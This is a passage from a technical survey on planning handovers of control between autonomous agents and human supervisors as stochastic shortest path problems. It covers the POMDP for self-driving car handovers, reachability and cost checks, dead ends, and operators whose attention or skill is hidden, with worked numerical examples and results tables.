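Better messages alone will rarely make a system strong. If a driver takes over in time on 95% of attempts, the car is still in control on a road it cannot drive in the other 5%. The car therefore needs a safe way to abandon the attempt. Wray and colleagues let it pull over, and represent the parked car as a third controller that can safely stay anywhere but can't move. The car can then ask the driver again from the roadside. As long as each request has some chance of success, the driver will eventually take over with probability 1, so a proper policy exists. Waiting takes time, so both standard conditions for an SSP hold.

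The costs in the POMDP determine when the car pulls over. Aborting while time remains and running out of time without aborting both carry a large penalty, but aborting at the last moment has no penalty. Wray proves that an optimal message policy never lets time run out without a handover or an abort, and that the car is therefore a strong system. The proof assumes that the POMDP is solved exactly, but the tests used an approximate solver. A builder can avoid relying on the solver by requiring the car to abort when the timer reaches zero.

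The guarantee also depends on there always being somewhere to pull over, which may not be true in a tunnel or on a narrow bridge. The model also assumes that a driver who takes control can drive safely. Feng points out that a driver who glances at the road and replies "I'm ready" may have understood the situation or may just be complying. Zilberstein suggests that a strong system should tolerate human error, for example by overriding human actions that lead to dead ends, but the driving model has no such mechanism.

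### The tests in ten cities

Wray and colleagues tested the model on road data from OpenStreetMap for ten American cities, with maps of 198 to 960 states. They compared a human driving alone, the car driving alone, and the two sharing control. Wray's dissertation gives the results of 100 trials for each city. The last column shows how much of the time the car drove itself on roads where it could.

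| City | Human alone (seconds) | Car alone (seconds) | Shared control (seconds) | Autonomous share under shared control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 128 | Goal not reached | 128 | 13% |
| Baltimore | 146 | 232 | 154 | 46% |
| Boston | 136 | Goal not reached | 140 | 95% |
| Chicago | 99 | Goal not reached | 142 | 85% |
| Denver | 128 | Goal not reached | 132 | 81% |
| Los Angeles | 120 | Goal not reached | 120 | 42% |
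| New York City | 294 | Goal not reached | 313 | 54% |
| Pittsburgh | 81 | Goal not reached | 89 | 8% |
| San Francisco | 151 | 183 | 174 | 80% |
| Seattle | 111 | 138 | 111 | 0% |

Driving alone, the car could reach the goal in only three of the ten cities, and it took 21% to 59% longer than the human in those three. With shared control, it reached the goal in all ten. In total, the shared trips took about 8% longer than the human's, although the Chicago trip took 43% longer. A plan that minimised only travel time should never be slower than the human, who can drive every road. The extra time probably comes from a rule that makes the car try to take control on roads where the driver prefers autonomy, since a failed attempt can leave it parked.

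These tests show that the planner can combine two controllers with different abilities on real maps. They simulated the driver's responses, so they don't show whether the driver model is realistic. Wray also connected a real car to a driving simulator, but left full experiments with human drivers to later work.

### Attention levels, open questions and advice

An earlier paper, *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Cooperative Control and Adjustable Autonomy* (Mouaddib, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2010), includes the slow return of human attention in the planning problem. It uses a mixed Markov decision process whose state includes the operator's level of attention. The robot can ask for more attention, but the level rises by at most one per step, and the operator can take control only at the highest level. Changes of level are probabilistic because the operator may refuse or ignore a request.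 The robot, however, can take control back at any time.

This lets the robot plan its requests around its route. Suppose the operator is three levels below full attention and each request raises the level with probability 0.7. A robot that starts asking three steps before difficult ground will have the operator ready in time with probability 0.34. Starting five steps before raises that probability to 0.84. Mouaddib and colleagues tried the method on a small Koala robot, which drove itself through open areas and asked for help in cluttered ones. They report that it worked but give no measurements. Their model is simpler than a POMDP because it treats the operator's attention level as known, but it multiplies the state space by the number of levels.

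Both models suit tasks in which the agent needs help by a certain point. In other tasks, a late answer only causes delay. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) recount in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* that Scerri and colleagues modelled transfers of control with uncertain human response times as early as 2002. In the 2026 model, a software agent lacks a piece of information and can search for it or ask a human, who is available with a fixed probability in each period. Until the human answers or the agent finds the information itself, the question stays open and the agent can do any work that doesn't depend on the answer.

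An agent with other work to do may do better by asking for a handover early. Suppose the human is available in a quarter of periods and the agent has three periods of other work. If the agent finishes that work before asking, the task takes seven periods on average. If it asks at the start, the wait and the work overlap, and the average falls to about 4.7. A car gains in the same way by asking for a handover well before a difficult road.

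Wang and colleagues also show that when several agents share one human, no rule that considers each agent separately can be optimal. When one person supervises a fleet of robots, for example, the chance that the supervisor accepts one robot's request in time depends on the other robots' requests, so a handover function fitted to a single robot will be wrong when the supervisor is busy.

The agent can sometimes avoid a handover by getting advice instead. Vanhée, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2019), in *Augmenting Markov Decision Processes with Advising*, let an operator mark areas of a robot's map as desired, undesired or forbidden, and ban particular actions. The planner applies the bans on actions first, then balances reaching goals against avoiding forbidden areas, and takes the desired and undesired areas into account last. The robot keeps control throughout, so the model needs no probability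 of acceptance. The operator can also give the advice before the robot sets out, when there is no deadline.

In one test, a robot had to avoid a virtual hole that its planner had no information about. Marking the hole took 8.1 seconds of the operator's time, while driving the robot remotely took 27.2. The robot was slower with this advice, taking 43.4 seconds to finish, but it could reuse the markings on later trips. When the operator instead had to reject unsuitable plans one by one, the task took 75.2 seconds and 34.9 seconds of the operator's time. Advice works when the robot lacks information, but it doesn't help a car that lacks the skill or permission to drive on a particular road.

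### When to rely on a handover

Suppose a car can take a short route on which the driver must take over at some point, or a longer route that it can drive by itself. The short route takes 20 minutes if the handover succeeds, and the long one always takes 24. Each request succeeds with probability 0.7. If every request fails, the car pulls over and loses 60 minutes. If the requests are independent and have no cost, the expected time on the short route with up to $n$ requests is

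$$20 + 60 \times 0.3^{\,n}.$$

This is 38 minutes with one request, 25.4 with two and 21.6 with three. The car should therefore choose the short route only if it has time for at least three requests. In general, the short route is better when the probability that all requests fail is below $4/60$, or about 6.7%.

Adding a penalty for annoying the human with requests changes the best route only if the penalty is large. A car that may ask three times makes 1.39 requests on average, so the short route remains better as long as the penalty per request is equivalent to less than 1.7 minutes. The time available for requests is usually the tighter limit. If the car must allow ten seconds for each response, three requests need thirty seconds of driving before the handover point. With only 25 seconds, it can make two requests and should take the long route.

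Drivers' response times vary too much across studies for a builder to rely on a single figure. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on takeovers from automated cars and cites an analysis that found mean takeover times from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an average of 2.72. The distributions usually have a long tail of slow drivers, so a builder should estimate the share of drivers who respond within the available time instead of relying on the mean.

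Liang and colleagues found that giving drivers somewhat more time than they need improves results, but giving them too much makes results worse, partly because drivers may take an early request for a false alarm. Tight deadlines tend to make drivers respond faster but drive less well. The POMDP of Wray and colleagues can't represent this faster response because its chance of a handover depends on the time since the last message, not on the time left.

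The time lost when a handover fails depends on what happens after the car pulls over. A loss of 60 minutes might be realistic if the car has to wait for someone to collect it. If the driver is still in the seat and the car can ask again every five minutes, with the same chance of success, the average delay is about 7 minutes. The short route then takes 22.1 minutes on average, even with a single request before the handover point, and is the better choice.

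The assumption that requests are independent matters even more. Suppose the driver is attentive with probability 0.75 and distracted otherwise, and accepts each request with probability 0.9 when attentive and 0.1 when distracted. The first request still succeeds with probability 0.7. But if it fails, the driver is probably distracted, and the second succeeds with probability only 0.3. With three requests, the expected time is now 31 minutes instead of 21.6, so the car should take the long route. The short route becomes the better choice only if the car has time for at least thirteen requests.

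Repeating a request may work better if the agent changes what it says. In an example from *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025), a robot's estimate of the chance that a person would help fell to 0.05 after two refusals. The robot then explained that it could not use scissors, the person accepted the next two requests, and the estimate rose to 0.8. A builder should therefore estimate the success rate of the agent's whole sequence of messages. Multiplying the failure rate of a single request by itself for each repeat can make a handover look much safer than it is.

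## Checking that the goal can still be reached

A supervisor who refuses every request can leave an agent with no plan that reaches its goal. Standard solvers assume that such a plan exists, and value iteration may never converge if it doesn't. Adding a human can also create a zero-cost loop, in which case the model's lowest-cost plan may never reach the goal. A builder can check for both problems before solving the extended model.

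### When the standard results carry over

The extended model is a Markov decision process if the takeover probability, the human's effect on the task and the human cost depend only on the extended state and action. Its transition probabilities then sum to 1. At the supervised level, for example, this holds because $T$ and $\tau$ each sum to 1 over the next states and the model weights them by $1-q$ and $q$. The standard theory applies whether randomness comes from the environment or from a person's behaviour, so a takeover is another random outcome.

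Every SSP result applies to the extended model if it also meets the two standard conditions: a proper policy exists, and every improper policy has infinite expected cost from some state. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis also cover policy iteration, which computes the cost of a policy, switches to a better action wherever there is one, and repeats. It finds an optimal policy if it starts from a proper one.

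Some optimal policy is still stationary, but only with respect to the extended state. It may seem inconsistent to someone who looks only at the task, because a robot at the kerb may wait if nobody has been watching and cross if somebody has.

### How the human can remove every proper policy

Basich and colleagues prove, as Proposition 1 of the journal version, that a competence-aware system may have no proper policy. Their example has a single level of autonomy, at which the agent must ask before every action. The human never gives permission in the start state, so the agent never leaves it. The underlying task may still be an ordinary SSP with an easy route to the goal, but the agent cannot take it because the autonomy profile $\kappa$ rules out acting without permission and the feedback profile $\lambda$ gives permission a probability of zero.

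The crossing example without the detour fails in the same way at $q=1$. Each attempt costs 2, and each override costs 5 and returns the robot to the kerb. The equation for the kerb becomes $V = 7 + V$, which has no finite solution. Value iteration adds 7 to the estimate in every sweep.

The goal can remain reachable even when a takeover is certain. With the footbridge open, the robot can still take the detour. And if the supervisor carries the robot to the door after half of the overrides, crossing has an expected cost of $7/(1-0.5) = 14$ even at $q=1$. The goal becomes unreachable only if neither the agent nor the human ever brings the system to a state from which the goal can be reached.

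Rules that are each sensible can also combine to make the goal unreachable. For example, the simulated car must either hand over control or get permission before it enters the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle. If another rule forbids handing control to a drowsy driver, and the drowsy driver never answers the request for permission, the car stays where it is until the obstacle moves.

Basich and colleagues suggest including a level like $l_0$, at which the human can always complete any action, perhaps at a high cost. The human can then carry out a proper policy for the original task one action at a time. This works only if $\kappa$ allows the level wherever the agent might otherwise get stuck and the human can accept control there. The handover only has to succeed some of the time, provided the agent can keep asking.

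### A test by backward search

A builder can find out whether a proper policy exists by searching backwards from the goal. In the formula below, $s$ is a state of the extended model, $a$ is an action together with a level that $\kappa$ allows, and $\bar T$ gives the extended transition probabilities. The search starts with the set $R_0=\{g\}$ and repeats

$$R_{k+1} = R_k \cup \{\, s : \text{some allowed } a \text{ has } \bar T(s' \mid s,a) > 0 \text{ for some } s' \in R_k \,\}.$$

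It stops when a round adds no states. A proper policy exists exactly when the final set contains every state.

If a state is not in the final set, no action allowed there can lead into the set, so the agent can never reach the goal from that state.

For the other direction, suppose the set contains every state, and let the policy take, in each non-goal state, the action that caused the search to add that state. Each step then has a positive chance of moving one round closer to the goal. With $n$ non-goal states, the policy therefore has at least probability $p>0$ of reaching the goal within $n$ steps, wherever it starts. The chance of not reaching the goal in $m$ successive blocks of $n$ steps is at most $(1-p)^m$, which tends to zero as $m$ grows, so the policy is proper.

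Guillot and Stauffer show that a breadth-first search can check that the goal can still be reached, in time proportional to the size of the graph of states, actions and possible transitions. The search also gives the builder a proper policy for starting policy iteration.

Suppose the supervisor overrides 1% of crossings and parks the robot in a bay, which it may leave only with permission that never comes. The search starts at the door and adds the kerb, because crossing can lead to the door, and the bridge, because walking on from it leads to the door. It never adds the bay, so no policy is proper. If the robot can act in the bay, the bay passes the test for a live state, but the robot still can't reach the goal from there.

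A builder who knows the start state can narrow the check to whether the agent can reach the goal from there with certainty. Guillot and Stauffer's method deletes every state with no path to the goal, along with every action that might lead to a deleted state, and then searches again. In the example, it deletes the bay and then the crossing, which has a 1% risk of leading there. The robot can still take the detour from the kerb and avoid the dead end. If the bridge is closed, the kerb has no actions left, so the method deletes it too, and no plan is certain to succeed.

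If the start state remains after the deletions, the builder can solve the reduced model as an ordinary SSP with the same objective, because no plan that reaches the goal with certainty could have used the deleted actions.

The test depends only on which probabilities are zero. With the bridge closed, a plan passes even when the override probability is 0.999, although crossing then has an expected cost of 6,995. A plan can therefore pass without being worth following. Small errors in estimated probabilities don't affect the result, but wrongly setting a rare event's probability to zero can.

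Loosening $\kappa$ can only add paths to the goal, so a model that has passed this check will still pass if the agent later gains access to more levels. But the new levels may also add loops, so the builder should check the costs again.

### Loops that cost nothing

The second standard condition holds whenever every step has a positive cost. In the extended model, this means that $w_1C + w_2\mu + w_3h$ must be positive for every allowed action outside the goal. It is positive if the action cost $C$ and its weight $w_1$ are positive and $\mu$ and $h$ are never negative.

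A builder who wants to encourage autonomy might break this rule by giving the unsupervised level a bonus. Suppose each minute of waiting at the kerb has a cost of 1 and the bonus is also 1 per minute. Waiting unsupervised then has zero cost, so the robot has no reason to cross. With a bonus of 1.5, each minute of waiting lowers the total cost by 0.5. The total can then fall without limit, so no optimal policy exists.

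The safer way to express the same preference is to raise the cost of the other levels, although this also makes routes with more steps less attractive. Replacing a bonus of 1 with an added cost of 1 on every other level adds 1 to the cost of every step.

Free loops can appear even when no cost is negative. A valid SSP can contain a free action that always makes progress, and that action becomes a free loop if a human refuses it. Basich and colleagues say that the costs of autonomy and of human effort can't create free loops, because neither is negative and the original task is a valid SSP. That is true if every action in the task has a positive cost.

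The same thing can happen if the builder assigns a cost to an action only when it runs, on the grounds that a robot refused permission to cross hasn't spent two minutes crossing. If asking also has zero cost and the supervisor never agrees, the robot can ask forever at no cost instead of taking a detour that costs 10. If the supervisor agrees 1% of the time, the policy of asking is proper, but the robot will ask 100 times on average to save 8 minutes. Adding a cost of 0.1 per request raises the expected cost of that plan to 12, so the robot takes the detour.

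A linear program can find such loops in a larger model. Let $x(s,a)$ be the share of its time that an agent that never finishes spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. With all sums over non-goal states, the program is

$$\min_{x \ge 0} \sum_{s,a} \bar C(s,a)\,x(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a x(s,a) = \sum_{s',a} \bar T(s \mid s',a)\,x(s',a) \ \text{ for each } s, \quad \sum_{s,a} x(s,a) = 1.$$

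The first constraint makes the agent enter each state as often as it leaves. The minimum is then the lowest average cost per step that the agent can incur without ever reaching the goal. If it is positive, the second standard condition holds. If it is zero or negative, and a proper policy exists, the condition fails. If no $x$ satisfies the constraints, every policy reaches the goal. Guillot and Stauffer use a similar program to look for loops of negative cost. Requiring the shares to sum to 1 lets the program find loops of zero cost too.

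Free loops are less harmful than negative ones. In *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions*, Bertsekas and Yu (2013) study models that have a proper policy and a finite optimal cost, and may have free loops. They prove that value iteration converges to the lowest cost of any proper policy if every starting value is at least that cost. The builder can meet this condition by starting from the costs of the proper policy that the backward search finds. A plan that never finishes may still have a lower cost, so this method restricts the agent to plans that finish. If a loop has a negative cost, the optimal cost can be minus infinity, and the method doesn't apply.

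### When a takeover ends the task

Some takeovers guarantee that the task eventually ends. Suppose that at every step there is a probability of at least $\varepsilon>0$ that a human takes over and ends the task, either by finishing it or by calling it off. Then the chance that the task is still running after $n$ steps is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, and the expected number of steps is at most $1/\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=0.05$, the task lasts at most 20 steps on average, and the chance that it lasts more than 100 is below 1%.

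If the builder counts such a takeover as reaching the goal state, every policy is proper. The guarantees hold even if a loop has a negative cost, because the agent can't stay in it forever. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis show that value iteration converges at a geometric rate when all policies are proper. Here each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most $1-\varepsilon$.

If the takeover probability is a constant $q$ and each takeover costs $K$, the Bellman equation becomes

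$$V(s) = \min_a \Big[\, C(s,a) + qK + (1-q) \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') \Big].$$

This is the equation for a discounted problem with a discount factor of $1-q$ and an extra cost of $qK$ at each step. Guillot and Stauffer likewise describe a discounted problem as an SSP in which every action has a fixed chance of leading straight to the goal. A discount factor of 0.9 is therefore equivalent to a 10% chance at each step that somebody ends the task at no cost.

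A discounted robot may prefer to wait, at a cost of 0.1 a step, because discounting has the same effect as a supervisor who will end the task at no cost. If the takeover has a cost of $K$ instead, the total cost is $1+K$ for waiting and $2+0.1K$ for crossing, so crossing is better once $K$ exceeds about 1.1. The builder should therefore set $K$ to cover the human's effort and any loss from an unfinished task.

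A takeover that returns control to the agent does not act as a discount. If the supervisor puts the robot back at the kerb, the robot still faces the full cost of crossing. The lower bound on the takeover probability must hold at every step. If the agent can choose a supervision level at which nobody can intervene, it may loop there forever. When $q$ varies with the state and action but never falls below $\varepsilon$, the discount factor varies too, and all policies still terminate.

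### Dead ends that the agent cannot avoid

If no plan is certain to reach the goal, the builder has to change the objective or give the agent more ways to recover. Suppose both routes to the door now carry some risk that the robot ends up in the bay permanently.

| Route | Cost | Chance of reaching the door | Chance of ending in the bay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Footbridge | 10 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

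One repair is to put the probability of reaching the goal before cost, in which case the robot takes the footbridge. Kolobov and colleagues solve such problems in two stages. The first computes $P^*(s)$, the highest probability of reaching the goal from each state, using

$$P^*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,P^*(s'), \qquad P^*(g)=1.$$

Free loops also cause trouble here, because this equation has no costs to discourage them. If the robot can wait at the kerb, the equation there becomes $P = \max(0.98, P)$, and every number from 0.98 to 1 solves it. Value iteration gives the right answer if it starts from zero everywhere except at the goal. To allow other starting values, Kolobov and colleagues add a step that detects and removes these loops.

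The second stage keeps only the actions that achieve the maximum and minimises the expected cost of successful trips. It replaces each transition probability with

$$\frac{T(s' \mid s,a)\,P^*(s')}{P^*(s)},$$

which is the probability of moving to $s'$ given that the agent will eventually reach the goal. The resulting model has no dead ends, so an ordinary SSP solver can handle it.

This objective never accepts a higher risk of failure to save time or money. The robot would choose the footbridge even if it took 1,000 minutes and improved the chance of success by only one in a million. The second stage also ignores time and money spent on trips that fail.

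A finite penalty $D$ for failure does allow a trade. Kolobov and colleagues show that it is equivalent to adding an action to every state that costs $D$ and leads straight to the goal. The Bellman equation becomes

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{ D,\ \min_a \Big[ C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') \Big] \Big\}.$$

With the extra action, every state has a path to the goal, so a proper policy always exists in the model, but in practice taking that action means giving up.

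In the example, the road has cost $2+0.1D$ and the footbridge has cost $10+0.02D$, so the two are equal when the penalty $D$ is 100. The robot takes the road when $D$ is lower. When $D$ is higher, it takes the footbridge, which is also its choice under the probability-first objective. Kolobov and colleagues prove that there is always a finite penalty above which the optimal policies are the same as under the probability-first objective.

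At or below the threshold, the expected cost may be a poor guide to the chance of success. At $D=100$, both routes have an expected cost of 12, although one fails five times as often as the other. In an example from Kolobov and colleagues, with a penalty of 4, a policy that always reaches the goal has the same expected cost as one that reaches it half the time. A builder who cares about the probability of success should compute it separately for the chosen policy.

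Kolobov and colleagues know of no principled way to find the threshold, but they had little trouble guessing a large enough penalty. In 21 standard test problems, a penalty of 500 always gave a policy that was also optimal under the probability-first objective, and solving the penalised version was at least ten times faster. If $D$ measures a real loss, however, it doesn't need to exceed the threshold. If the loss from failure is 50, for example, taking the road is the right decision.

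### Adding human help as an action

The third repair lets the agent ask for help when it is stuck. *Human-Help in Automated Planning Under Uncertainty* (Andrés Franch, 2018) adds human actions that can change facts about the world, such as whether a door is open. If these actions can change every fact with certainty, a path to the goal exists from every state. People who can do less may not be able to free the agent from every dead end, so the builder should rerun the backward search with the human actions included.

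Andrés Franch concludes that a model with unlimited help is always an SSP, but he proves only that a proper policy exists. One of his own examples contains a loop with a cost of −1 that remains when help is added, so whoever builds the model still has to check the costs.

If the human always finishes the task, asking for help has the same effect on the equations as giving up at a cost of $D$, although the parcel still arrives. The equations change if the human only frees the robot and it has to continue by itself. Suppose someone returns it from the bay to the kerb at a cost of $H$. The road then costs $(2+0.1H)/0.9$ and the footbridge $(10+0.02H)/0.98$. These are equal at $H=88$ instead of 100, because a rescued robot still has to make the trip, which costs another 12.

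The cost of help is often hard to estimate because people's willingness to help a robot varies from day to day. Andrés Franch therefore considers objectives that limit the use of help without needing its exact cost. One minimises the probability that the agent uses any help, while requiring it to reach the goal with certainty. If people can always get the agent from a dead end to the goal, this is the same as maximising the probability that it succeeds alone. With this objective, the robot in the example takes the footbridge and needs help on 2% of trips.

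Andrés Franch found that directly minimising the probability of using help was too slow even for very small problems. A faster method adds a penalty the first time the agent uses help and none after that. The state must then record whether the agent has used help, which can double the number of states. Andrés Franch proves that a large enough penalty ensures the lowest possible probability of using help.

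He suggests finding a large enough penalty by raising it until the policy stops changing. This worked in his tests, but the search can stop too soon. In the example above, if help always finishes the task, raising the penalty from 20 to 40 doesn't change the best route, but the route switches at 100.

Once the agent has incurred the one-time penalty, it has little reason to limit further requests. This may be right if a technician has to travel to the robot and can then easily do several jobs. If each job takes up someone's time, the builder can instead put a high penalty on every human action, to minimise the expected number of actions. The two objectives can favour different plans. Suppose one route strands the robot on 10% of trips and freeing it takes three human actions, while another strands it on 20% of trips and freeing it takes one. The first route is less likely to need help, but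 it needs an average of 0.3 human actions per trip, compared with 0.2 for the second.

Andrés Franch tested the penalty and the cost per action on problems with missing keys, robots that may break down and cars that may get flat tyres. He reports that the plans used help only when necessary. The largest problem had more than $3 \times 10^{18}$ states, although some of these could never occur. The tests show that standard solvers can plan with human help in large problems, but not how people respond, because help in the model always arrives and works.

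He also states that with a high enough cost per human action, the agent will ask for help only at dead ends. This is true if one human action can always finish the task, but not in general. Suppose a robot at the kerb crosses successfully half the time and otherwise ends up where it needs three human actions to reach the door. Crossing then requires 1.5 human actions on average. If one human action can carry the robot from the kerb to the door, the best plan is to ask at the kerb, even though the kerb is not a dead end.

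## Planning when the human's attention or skill is hidden

A supervisor watching the road may override a robot far more often than one reading email. Whether the model can remain an SSP depends on whether the agent can observe the supervisor's attention.

### Attention that the agent can observe

Fu and Topcu (2014), in *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints*, combine three Markov decision processes. One describes the task under the autonomous controller, one describes it under the human, and one describes the human's attention. A state of the combined model is a pair $(s,\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the level of attention. An action $(a,e)$ consists of a task action $a$ and a request $e$, such as a request to pay more attention. If $i$ is the controller that acts, then

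$$\bar T\big((s',\theta') \mid (s,\theta),(a,e)\big) = T_i(s' \mid s,a)\,T_\Theta(\theta' \mid \theta,e).$$

As in the earlier model by Mouaddib and colleagues, the human can take control only at certain levels of attention, so the agent may have to ask for attention before it needs help.

In their example, a robot arm puts objects in a box. The arm alone succeeds in 85% of attempts on small objects and 50% on large ones, while a remote operator controlling it succeeds in 95% and 75%. A step that ends with the operator attentive counts as 10 units of effort, and any other step counts as 5. For a large object, the arm alone needs two attempts on average, or 10 units of effort, while an operator who stays attentive needs 1.33 attempts, or 13.3 units. The fastest plan therefore uses the operator, while the plan with the least effort leaves the arm to work alone. When speed has a weight of 0.8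 and effort 0.2, the best plan uses the operator for the large object and asks them to be less attentive once only the small one is left.

Fu and Topcu discount future costs and treat effort as a separate objective, so their model is not an SSP. A builder can use the same pairs of states in an SSP by adding effort to the human cost $h$ and removing the discount. Their model also keeps the human's success rates the same at every attention level, although they note that a tired or bored operator may perform worse. The builder can include this effect by letting the human transition function $\tau$ depend on $\theta$.

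*A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) includes the level of autonomy and the human's attention in an "interaction context". This short paper states that the model reduces to an ordinary Markov decision process, which the full paper by Shekhar and colleagues proves. The context and the proposed action together determine the rule for what happens next. For example, the human may consider the robot's advice, or a recovery routine may start because the human isn't paying attention. Each rule's probabilities depend only on the current state and action, as a Markov decision process requires. The proof requires a finite number of contexts, all of which the agent can observe.

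One of their worked examples can be used to estimate how much it helps to observe attention. A robot can cross a bridge by itself for an expected reward of about 120, or advise the human to take a better bridge. The expected reward for advising is about 132 if the human accepts and 16.6 if not, so advising is better only if the human accepts with probability at least 0.90. They assume this probability is 0.95 when attention is high and 0.2 when it is low. A robot that can observe attention should advise when it is high and cross alone when it is low, for an average of 123 if both are equally likely. A robot that can't observe attention should always cross alone, because always advising would average only 83. Observing attention therefore raises the expected reward by just 3 in this example, which may not justify the cost of an eye tracker.

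### A supervisor of unknown type

Hidden attention matters more in the crossing example. As before, there is no traffic, each attempt to cross costs 2, and each override costs 5 and returns the robot to the kerb. The detour costs 10. The supervisor is now either attentive ($q=0.8$) or lax ($q=0.2$), with equal probability, and doesn't change during the trip.

Always crossing has an expected cost of 30 with an attentive supervisor and 3.75 with a lax one, an average of 16.9. A builder might instead put the average, $q=0.5$, into the formula $(2+5q)/(1-q)$, which gives an expected cost of 9, so the robot would keep trying to cross. This estimate is too low because it assumes that a randomly chosen supervisor takes over after each override. If that happened after only half of the overrides, always crossing would cost 10.9.

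The robot can do better by learning from overrides. If $b$ is its belief that the supervisor is attentive, an override changes that belief to

$$b' = \frac{0.8\,b}{0.8\,b + 0.2\,(1-b)}.$$

One override raises the belief from 0.5 to $0.4/(0.4+0.1)=0.8$. The probability that the supervisor overrides the next attempt rises from 0.5 to $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. The table gives the expected cost of making a limited number of attempts before taking the detour.

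| Maximum attempts | Attentive supervisor | Lax supervisor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 14 | 5 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 17.2 | 4 | 10.6 |
| 3 | 19.8 | 3.8 | 11.8 |
| No limit | 30 | 3.75 | 16.9 |

The best plan is to cross once and take the detour after an override. Its average cost is $2 + 0.5 \times 5 + 0.5 \times 10 = 9.5$.

For other beliefs, one attempt followed by the detour costs $5+9b$, which is less than 10 when $b$ is below $5/9$, or about 0.56. An override can only raise the belief, so a robot whose belief has passed this threshold should not try again. A robot that starts with a belief of 0.2 should make up to two attempts, because the first override raises its belief to 0.5 and the second raises it to 0.8.

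If the robot knew the supervisor's type, it would take the detour with an attentive supervisor and cross with a lax one, at an average cost of 6.9. Perfect information is therefore worth up to 2.6 minutes per trip.

Records of past crossings can also give a builder a misleading average override rate. A robot that always crosses makes five attempts per trip with an attentive supervisor and 1.25 with a lax one, so supervisors override 68% of its attempts, not 50%. With $q=0.68$, the simple model correctly predicts a cost of 16.9 for always crossing, and its best plan is the detour. It still can't find the plan that costs 9.5, because it doesn't distinguish the first attempt from later ones.

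A counter in the state fixes this. Averaged over the two types, the override probability is 0.5 at the first attempt, 0.68 at the second and 0.76 at the third, and approaches 0.8 after that. A supervisor who was losing patience could produce the same sequence, so the overrides on a single trip can't distinguish the two explanations. The difference matters if the robot can pause, since a pause might calm an impatient supervisor but wouldn't change a supervisor's fixed type.

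### Learning about an operator from results

In *Shared Autonomy Systems with Stochastic Operator Models*, Costen, Rigter and colleagues use beliefs to decide who should control a task at each step. Each operator, human or automated, has one or more performance states, such as alert and tired, and each state has its own transition probabilities for the task. An operator's state can change at different rates during work and rest. The system observes the task but not the performance states, so it updates its belief about them by comparing how likely each one was to produce the latest result.

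This is a mixed-observability Markov decision process, a POMDP in which the agent can observe part of the state. The agent needs a belief only about the hidden part, which makes planning easier than in a POMDP where the whole state is uncertain. The builder also doesn't need to model an eye tracker or other sensor, because the agent uses task results as evidence.

The first test used a simulated drone that had to take a good photograph at each of four places. A photograph was good with probability 0.9 if an alert human was in control, 0.3 if the human was tired, and 0.6 if the drone flew itself. Moving to another place used 60 units of petrol, and staying for another photograph used 20. The human started alert, could become tired after any task, and then stayed tired.

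If only the next photograph matters, the human is the better choice when the probability that they are alert is above 0.5. Suppose this probability is 0.9 and the human takes a bad photograph. The probability falls to $0.09/(0.09+0.07)$, or about 0.56, so the human should probably get another try. After a second bad photograph it falls to about 0.16, and the drone should take over. These figures ignore the chance that the human became tired between attempts.

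Costen and colleagues compared their belief-based planner with two that didn't learn from the photographs. One assumed that the human became tired after a fixed number of tasks, and the other drew the human's condition at random from the fatigue model. Over 2,000 simulations, the belief-based planner used less petrol than either. The plotted averages lie between roughly 520 and 545 units, so the saving was at most about 5%. The saving was much larger when the planners assumed fatigue after about seven tasks but the human tired sooner. The fixed-schedule planner kept giving control to a tired human, while the belief-based planner detected the failures and stopped.

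Their second test is closer to the crossing example because the human's skill was hidden but fixed. The system chose whether a human or an automated player took each shot in the computer game Angry Birds, on a level with five birds to shoot and six pigs to hit. Two programs stood in for the human. One had won the game's AI competition twice, and the other aimed at random pigs and ignored obstacles. Costen and colleagues recorded 150 games by each player to estimate the transition probabilities. The baseline planner used a single human model that mixed the two programs' results in the correct proportions.

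The two planners did about equally well when nearly all the humans were skilled or nearly all were unskilled, but the planner with a belief hit more pigs when a quarter, half or three-quarters were skilled. As far as the tests could show, it performed about as well even if it always started by assuming a 50% chance that the human was skilled, rather than knowing the true proportion.

These results support using a belief when operators differ widely, but software simulated the human in both tests. The drone planners were also given the exact success rates of an alert and a tired human. A builder who has to estimate those rates from a few hours of observation may gain less.

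In this model, the human takes control only when the system chooses them. To allow overrides, the builder can give each performance state its own $q$, so that each override also provides evidence about the human's performance state. *Multi-robot allocation of assistance from a shared uncertain operator* (Costen, Gautier and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to several robots that share one operator whose attention or skill is hidden.

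### Adding levels of autonomy

*Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness* (Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein, 2023) combines operators whose condition changes with the levels of autonomy used in competence-aware systems. The state also includes the condition of every operator and other facts, such as the weather or how many vehicles need help. The feedback profile $\lambda$, the human transition function $\tau$ and the human cost $h$ can depend on this information. The transition function is that of a competence-aware system multiplied by the probability of the change in the operators' condition.

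However, the system can observe all of this information, so the model doesn't solve the problem of hidden attention, which Mahmud and colleagues leave to future work. It does show what a planner loses by ignoring differences between operators.

In one example, a robot can earn a reward of 100 at a destination across ice or 10 at a nearer one. An expert operator can drive on ice, but an apprentice will probably slide into the water. Each is on duty half the time. A model with a single average operator predicts that driving on ice will succeed about half the time, so the robot always goes to the nearer destination and earns 10. A robot that knows who is on duty crosses the ice only with the expert and earns an average of 55, before subtracting the cost of the operator's help.

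Mahmud and colleagues tested the model on a drone task in which the operator could be available, partly available or busy. They compared it with five other methods, all of which had accurate models of the operators' responses.

| Method | Human cost | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Human does everything | 240.8 | 21.7 |
| Random choice of operator | 162.2 | 48.8 |
| Best operator, ignoring human cost | 178.4 | 107.4 |
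| Levels of autonomy, ignoring the operator's condition | 143.7 | 116.0 |
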